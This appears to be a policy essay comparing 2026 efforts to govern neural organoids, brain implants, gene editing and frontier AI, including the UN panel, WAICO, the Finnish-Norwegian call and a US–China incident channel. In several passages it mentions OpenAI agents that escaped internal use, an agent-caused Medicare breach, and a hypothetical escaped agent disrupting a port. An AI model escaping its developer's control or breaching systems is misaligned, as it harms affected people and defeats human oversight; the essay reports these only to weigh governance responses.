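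Neural organoids are small three-dimensional clusters of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. Scientists use them to study diseases they cannot safely investigate in a living brain. Some scientists and ethicists want a standing international process to follow the field, because organoids are becoming more complex and there is no agreed test for whether one can feel pain.

Critics of special oversight can point to the 2021 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research. The society found no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in brain organoids that would justify specialised review. These organoids lack a body, ordinary senses and much of a brain's structure, and extra reviews could slow research that helps patients.

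The cells in a CL1 raise a related question because they do receive signals from a simulated world. The Pong researchers called their cultures sentient, and other scientists protested. Salles and Farisco (2024), in *Neuroethics and AI ethics*, explain that many people take "sentience" to mean a morally important form of consciousness, whereas the cells in dispute had adapted their activity towards a goal. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings, so response alone doesn't show feeling. A plausible first step is to agree on terms and on which signs should trigger a review. An expert panel could do that without power over governments, and could change its advice as the evidence changed.

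### What happened after the first gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants may inherit, is a useful test of non-binding oversight. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that using it to create a pregnancy would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a third child was born later. Chinese guidelines already prohibited creating pregnancies from edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans, but none stopped him.

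The World Health Organization then set up an expert committee and a registry of research, and in 2021 it recommended ways to report suspicious work, but it could not compel anyone to use them. A Chinese court sentenced He under national law to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and China later made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos.

By the end of 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed another such birth. Professional condemnation probably helped, as did criminal law and the difficulty of editing an embryo safely, but the record does not show how much each contributed. The restraint may not last. In 2025 American start-ups raised money to study embryo editing, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that one of them, Preventive, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless research showed the technique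 to be safe.

Binding rules also failed to prevent He Jiankui's heritable gene editing in 2018. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention has prohibited such editing since 1997, but it binds only about 30 European states, not China. A stronger treaty would have stopped him only if China had joined and enforced it.

International recommendations can define misconduct and encourage states to legislate, but they are a poor way to detect a determined offender. Brain implants may be easier to police than edited embryos because they require a neurosurgeon, a hospital and months of follow-up. Remote experiments on neurons involve fewer people who could report misconduct.

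### Restored speech and forecasts of merging

Some calls for world governance assume that people will soon merge with AI. Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term aim is a kind of symbiosis with AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s tiny machines in the brain will connect it to the cloud, and that by 2045 this will have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold.

Researchers have demonstrated much narrower uses. Paralysed people have used implants to move cursors, type, grasp objects and speak through a synthetic voice. In 2024 Neuralink reported that Arbaugh controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy, while its own engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse. That is remarkable for someone who cannot move his hands, but it restores an ability most people already have and does not show that an implant can add memories or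 improve judgement.

Experts at the Berlin conference warned against filling this gap with speculation. The philosopher Michael Pauen argued that an implant could in principle replace a mental function if it did the same job, but said scientists know far too little about individual brains to make ambitious predictions. Niels Birbaumer, a pioneer of BCIs, opposed implanting them in healthy people because the long-term effects are poorly understood. Radu expects typing by thought to arrive much sooner than sharing thoughts between implants, which may take decades.

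Patients with existing implants already need protection, whereas a treaty focused on merging minds with machines would give inspectors almost nothing to examine today. Governments could still reasonably prepare for human enhancement before it arrives, especially in armies, where soldiers may find it hard to refuse.

### Is a supranational body needed?

The methods used to govern AI chips are poorly suited to biological systems. If Singapore installed all 1,000 planned CL1 units, they would draw about 25 kilowatts, roughly a thousandth of the power of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. The number of cells would be a poor measure of what they could do, and nobody has established a danger threshold for them. Cells can also be grown from a small sample, so no country controls a bottleneck like the one in advanced chipmaking. Carter similarly contrasts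 nuclear material, which is scarce and observable, with the software in neurotechnology, which spreads quickly through supply chains.

Medical implants are easier to count, because hospitals record each operation. But those records describe people's bodies and illnesses, so an international inspector who demanded them would intrude far more than one who read the serial numbers in a data centre. Headsets and recordings are harder to trace, and collecting enough information to track them all would threaten the privacy that the rules are meant to protect.

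Of the general tests for international rules, regulatory arbitrage seemed more relevant to implants than cross-border harm, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Understanding the Ethical Issues of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (Livanis, Voultsos and colleagues, 2024) relays a concern that researchers from countries with strict rules may move enhancement experiments to China. But CorTec moved to the United States, whose regulator also requires evidence of safety. The paper also cites doubts that states will soon agree on common BCI rules, partly because China and the United States see military and commercial value in the technology.

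The strongest case for binding international rules is to protect patients when the foreign maker of their implant goes out of business. A smaller country has little influence over an American or Chinese company, and none after the company has failed. States could agree that their regulators will approve an implant only after its maker has set aside money for support and deposited its software and repair instructions with an independent custodian. If support for each of the 350 Argus users had cost $2,000 a year, ten years of support would have cost $7 million, or $20,000 per patient, about 13 per cent of the implant's price. The real cost could be higher, since even a small group of patients needs engineers and a stock of parts.

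National authorities could enforce such an agreement without a supranational regulator by making the deposit a condition of approval. If the company closed, a court in the patient's country could release the repair instructions. A common fund would be more useful for people in countries whose regulators cannot supervise a custodian. It would need power over money and technical records, but not over what anyone may connect to a brain.

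## The rival attempts of 2026 to found a world AI body

National regulators can supervise most brain implants, but in 2026 many governments wanted international arrangements for the most advanced AI models. They pursued four separate efforts. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and a global conference. China and 28 other states signed a treaty founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Finland and Norway led a call for an institution that could set standards and help verify that developers follow them. The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. None of the four is known to have the power to overrule a government.

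| | UN panel, Dialogue and Bridgetown call | WAICO | Finnish-Norwegian call | US–China dialogue and channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founding text | General Assembly resolution, August 2025; call for talks, November 2026 | Treaty of 16 July 2026 | Joint statement of 21 September 2026 | Separate summit statements, September 2026 |
| Members | All 193 UN states; 40 experts on the panel | 29 signatories in July, 38 by November | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | The United States and China |
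| Powers | Assess, discuss and recommend | Training, joint projects, common approaches to standards | None yet; signatories want standards, verification and emergency meetings | Talks and notice of incidents |
| Money | Voluntary fund, with a suggested target of up to $3 billion | No budget in public summaries; separate Chinese aid pledges | None | None mentioned |
| Absentees | Taiwan, which is not a UN member; the United States objects to the panel | Among the first 29: the United States, Japan, India and every EU country | The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India | Everyone else |

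### The United Nations track

In Resolution 79/325 (2025), the UN General Assembly set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members write a yearly report that summarizes research on the benefits and risks of AI but does not prescribe policies, and governments discuss the report at the Dialogue. Neither body covers military AI.

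The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by an overwhelming vote, over strong objections from the United States, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States could not block the panel because no state has a veto in the Assembly, but the panel cannot require it to do anything.

*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel released a preliminary report there, with evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, announced a Global Fund for AI, a network to help countries build AI skills, a pledge on child safety and an initiative on environmental transparency.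 Hickok and colleagues see growing international agreement in these developments. They have a stake in that view, since their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had proposed an international panel to the UN's advisers.

UN officials in Geneva sounded less hopeful. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, calling agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, said that binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the current political climate, and that national rules and company policies would spread abroad instead.

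The ITU also launched an AI for Good Global Commission that week. Its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but no academics or civil society groups. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed an open letter protesting this, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear of harm. Neither the American nor the Chinese government joined. The commission will promote access and trust, and is modelled on a broadband commission from 2010. After 15 years of that commission's advocacy, about a quarter of the world's people were still offline.

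The ITU's technical work may matter more. The ITU started a group on verifying the identity of AI agents, with support from Huawei, China Mobile, Thales and the French and South Korean governments. An identity standard would fill a gap that the Medicare breach exposed. Chinese institutions lead the ITU's work on testing AI models and on AI in robots. A country that writes the safety test for AI models gains influence wherever others adopt it, without having to win a vote at a summit.

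The Security Council is the only UN body that can issue binding orders to every member. On 23 September it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, at the request of France, which held the presidency. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) sets out the French argument that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes knowledge with harmful uses easier to get in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This is legally the most ambitious idea on the UN track, but the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could bind neither of them against its will.

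The last step of the year came in November, when the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. It ended with a call for member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. dpa-AFX reports that Guterres called the framework a common foundation for AI safety, because existing protections are fragmented and governments are often "playing catch-up". He wants countries to develop it within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The call does not oblige any country to take part. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep the talks going for about eleven of those twelve months.

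### An organisation in Shanghai

China proposed WAICO in 2025, but no country had formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists the 29 states that signed. Ten are African and twelve are Asian, including China. The others are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

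Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation. That label suggests that members keep the right to refuse, as do the public summaries of the treaty. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* lists sharing experience and technology, aligning national strategies, and running joint research and education projects. Kazakhstan's summary, in Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, adds common approaches to governance, standards and safety, for civilian purposes only. None of these summaries mentions inspectors, penalties, voting rules or a budget.

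China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, and Xinhua reports that China was the first member to do so. Russia accepted the agreement by government decree later that month. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as a date of entry into force, but it is unclear whether that date applies to the treaty or only to the Russian decree.

The support promised so far comes from China. Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the training places were split evenly among WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. China could withdraw these pledges without asking the other members. It also hosts the organisation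 and keeps the treaty's official records, which gives it more influence than any other member even before any vote.

Observers disagree about whether WAICO, which is legally separate from the United Nations, competes with it. The Chinese business magazine *Caixin*, cited by China Economic Review, presents WAICO as a push to shape global rules outside the UN system. Its founders clearly value the UN's approval, however, and Russia's account describes the UN as the central forum for WAICO's work. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the signing and the next day called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. It also reports his remark that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI.

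### The Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris Call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators. It calls on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise. It also calls on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

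The statement had 22 signatories at launch and remained open to others. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries, but the list contains 20, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed.

The power to convene states could be useful, even if it sounds weak. Suppose evaluators find that a new model can attack a power grid without human help. The institution would call a meeting, the developer's government would explain what it planned to do, and other governments could prepare their defences or agree on a joint demand. No state would have to surrender control in advance. A threshold based on abilities also avoids the problem of a fixed compute cap, which becomes less effective as algorithms improve. But someone has to test the model and report the result. Today that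 is often the developer, which has a reason to test less thoroughly if it expects a bad result to involve twenty governments.

The first demand also has a gap. Tests just before public release could have missed the escaped OpenAI agents, which were in internal use. A company's own government also has to make the tests mandatory, and the United States and China, where most frontier developers work, did not sign.

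France and Britain stayed off the list too, and both had their own plans. Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chairs the G20. France sponsored the Paris Call for AI Security. President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to its principles.

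Macron's condition would give a voluntary text some force, since few AI companies could afford to lose their European sales. However, the EU would need new legislation to turn the Paris principles into terms of sale, and American objections to its technology rules would apply to those terms too.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington for three days in late September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and separate work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The next round of the dialogue was due by November.

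The AI channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. If an agent escaped from an American company's test and disrupted a port in Shenzhen, Chinese officials might take this for an attack, and a prompt message from Washington could prevent retaliation. But American officials can only pass on what they know, and OpenAI itself took weeks to record the Medicare breach.

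Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. The governments also describe the agreement differently. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. China's statement refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

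No report of the summit mentions limits on training or inspections of data centres. Still, this is the only one of the four tracks that includes both leading AI powers and commits each of them to something specific. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, told CBS News that regular meetings between officials suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries last. Officials who know each other would also find it easier to negotiate a stronger agreement if their leaders ever asked for one.

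### Why Washington and Beijing disagree

Trump said at the end of the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", citing its lead over China, which he put at between one and two years. He also gave that lead as a reason not to share, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

The argument is stronger against inspection than against talks. If the lead is real, inspectors in American laboratories would probably learn more than inspectors in Chinese ones. But a lead of a year or two is also a reason to bargain early, while the leader can ask for better terms. The United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb without having secured any agreement.

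The United States also objects to letting an international body decide. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At home, the administration prefers promises from companies. On 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reports in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). Foreign governments are not parties to it, so Australia could not use it to get the records of an agent that entered one of its websites.

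China gives almost the opposite reasons. Xi said WAICO answers a call from the Global South, meaning poorer countries mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. After the ratification, the foreign ministry promised practical cooperation so that every country could share AI's benefits. These aims probably also serve China's own interests. Training programmes and shared standards can win customers for Chinese models, and an organisation in Shanghai gives Beijing partners while American law keeps advanced chips from Chinese companies.

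At launch, neither China nor the United States had signed the Finnish-Norwegian text, the only one of the four that proposes international verification. China supports a world AI organisation and the United States opposes one, but the body China has so far supported is not known to have any means of inspecting Chinese developers.

### What the companies asked for

Some AI companies wanted more international coordination than the American government did. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work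 inside the company, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

The companies' promises cover embedded evaluators, the easiest part of the essay's three-part plan because it is the only one a company can introduce by itself. Rivals that agreed to hold back their products might break competition law unless governments gave them permission, and global cooperation needs governments from the start.

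Their reasons mix public and private interests. A developer that slows down alone will lose customers to one that doesn't, so each developer loses less if a limit applies to all. A limit may also protect the leading companies, because newcomers would have to catch up under rules that the leaders never faced. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

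OpenAI asked for mandatory rules on 9 September, but at the national level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). A single American law would be simpler for the company than fifty state laws, and it would leave foreign regulators out. At Bridgetown, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that its use in poorer countries needed to speed up. Microsoft would also profit from that, because it rents out computing power and sells AI services.

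### States without frontier developers

Most governments have to regulate AI systems that they neither built nor host. They want both protection from these systems and better access to them, and these aims can conflict. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's debate in September. Four years earlier, five delegations mentioned it. The UN's summary of the speeches, quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, lists control, accountability and fair access as the main concerns.

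Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that "the horse has already bolted" and that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the concentration of power. Guterres argued there that power was passing from states to a small number of companies and people, and that institutions from the 1940s, including the UN, were not equipped for the change. This differs from the usual complaint about rich countries, and a world body made up only of governments would not address it unless those governments could also control the companies.

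Kazakhstan gave a more practical reason for joining WAICO, saying it wanted to learn from other members and narrow its technological gap. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in July that the organisation could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Two months later he signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, as did the leaders of Kenya and South Africa, whose countries are founding members of WAICO. For these countries, the two projects are more like separate offers of training and safety than rivals. A country that accepts both also gives each group of sponsors a reason to improve its offer.

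Australia had a more immediate concern in the Medicare breach. Anthony Albanese's name appeared on the call two days after his office learned of the breach, although he may have decided to sign earlier. His government then chose to legislate nationally without waiting for an international institution.

### Who is represented and who could block

The tracks differ greatly in the population they cover, though population is a crude measure of representation. The shares below are estimates from recent UN population figures.

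| | Share of world population | Role in the supply of advanced chips | Who could block a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Nations | Nearly everyone | Every important country except Taiwan | Nobody alone in the General Assembly; any of five states in the Security Council |
| WAICO, first 29 members | About 37% | Mainly China's own chip industry | Unclear from the public summaries |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | About 6% | The Netherlands, where ASML makes its machines | No institution exists yet |
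| United States and China | About 22% | American chip designers and export law; China's own industry | Either country |

Nearly half of the people in WAICO's first 29 countries live in China. India, with almost 18 per cent of the world's population, was neither a first member of WAICO nor an original signatory of the call. A government's signature is also a poor substitute for public consent, and both lists include governments that voters cannot remove.

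Taiwan has no formal place on any of the four tracks, and its absence matters most in practice. A body that wanted to control chips at the factory would have to work through American export law or make a special arrangement with Taiwan.

People outside government had uneven access. Civil society groups took part in the Geneva Dialogue but had no seat on the ITU's commission, which included large technology companies and heads of state. Eleven AI leaders signed the Paris Call. The US–China channel is between officials. If legitimacy depends on who takes part, the UN track has the best claim to it, but its bodies have been able to include almost everyone partly because they decide little.

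### Everyone, or the states with the chips?

The usual case for a small club is that fewer members can agree more easily. Suppose every state independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposed rule. The probability that nobody objects is:

*193 UN members: 0.99^193 ≈ 0.14*

*38 WAICO members: 0.99^38 ≈ 0.68*

*2 states: 0.99^2 ≈ 0.98*

On these numbers, Baerbock's pessimism about 193 states looks justified. But some states are more likely to object than others. If the United States and China each had an even chance of objecting, they would agree only a quarter of the time, however few other states took part. A club saves time when it can exclude the likely objectors, but a club to limit advanced AI needs both countries.

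A chip club of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, without China, could restrict chips quickly. But it would mostly repeat existing American export controls, and the United States would have to share decisions that it now makes alone. If China joined, the club would include the main target of those controls and would need a new purpose, such as limits that both the United States and China accept or a common policy towards buyers elsewhere.

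The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an encouraging precedent. In 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device, seven supplier states began meeting in London to coordinate their export rules. They included the United States and the Soviet Union, despite the Cold War. The group grew to 48 governments, although its guidelines still aren't legally binding. It worked because rival suppliers shared an interest in stopping more countries from getting the bomb. Developing countries complained that a cartel was deciding who could have nuclear technology, and an AI version would meet the same complaint from Brazil or Indonesia. It would also start with less common ground, since the United States tries to keep advanced chips from China itself, while in 1975 both superpowers already had the bomb.

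A small club would still need help from outsiders. It would need local officials to stop chip smugglers, and an escaped AI agent could harm people in any country. A club that ignored other countries might have the power to restrict chips but would often lack the information to do it well. Universal membership is therefore most useful for functions that depend on information from many places, and least useful for decisions about limiting the largest training runs, which few countries could carry out.

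Incident reporting fits the universal model best, and it would require little of the powerful states, because no government would have to give up control of its chips or let a foreign inspector into a data centre. The Finnish-Norwegian leaders asked for shared reports of serious incidents. Washington rejects global governance, but it accepted a channel with Beijing for a similar purpose. The UN's planned talks on a risk framework could define a serious incident and extend such reporting to every member. The United States might still refuse any duty to report to 192 other countries, especially when the agents involved are mostly American.
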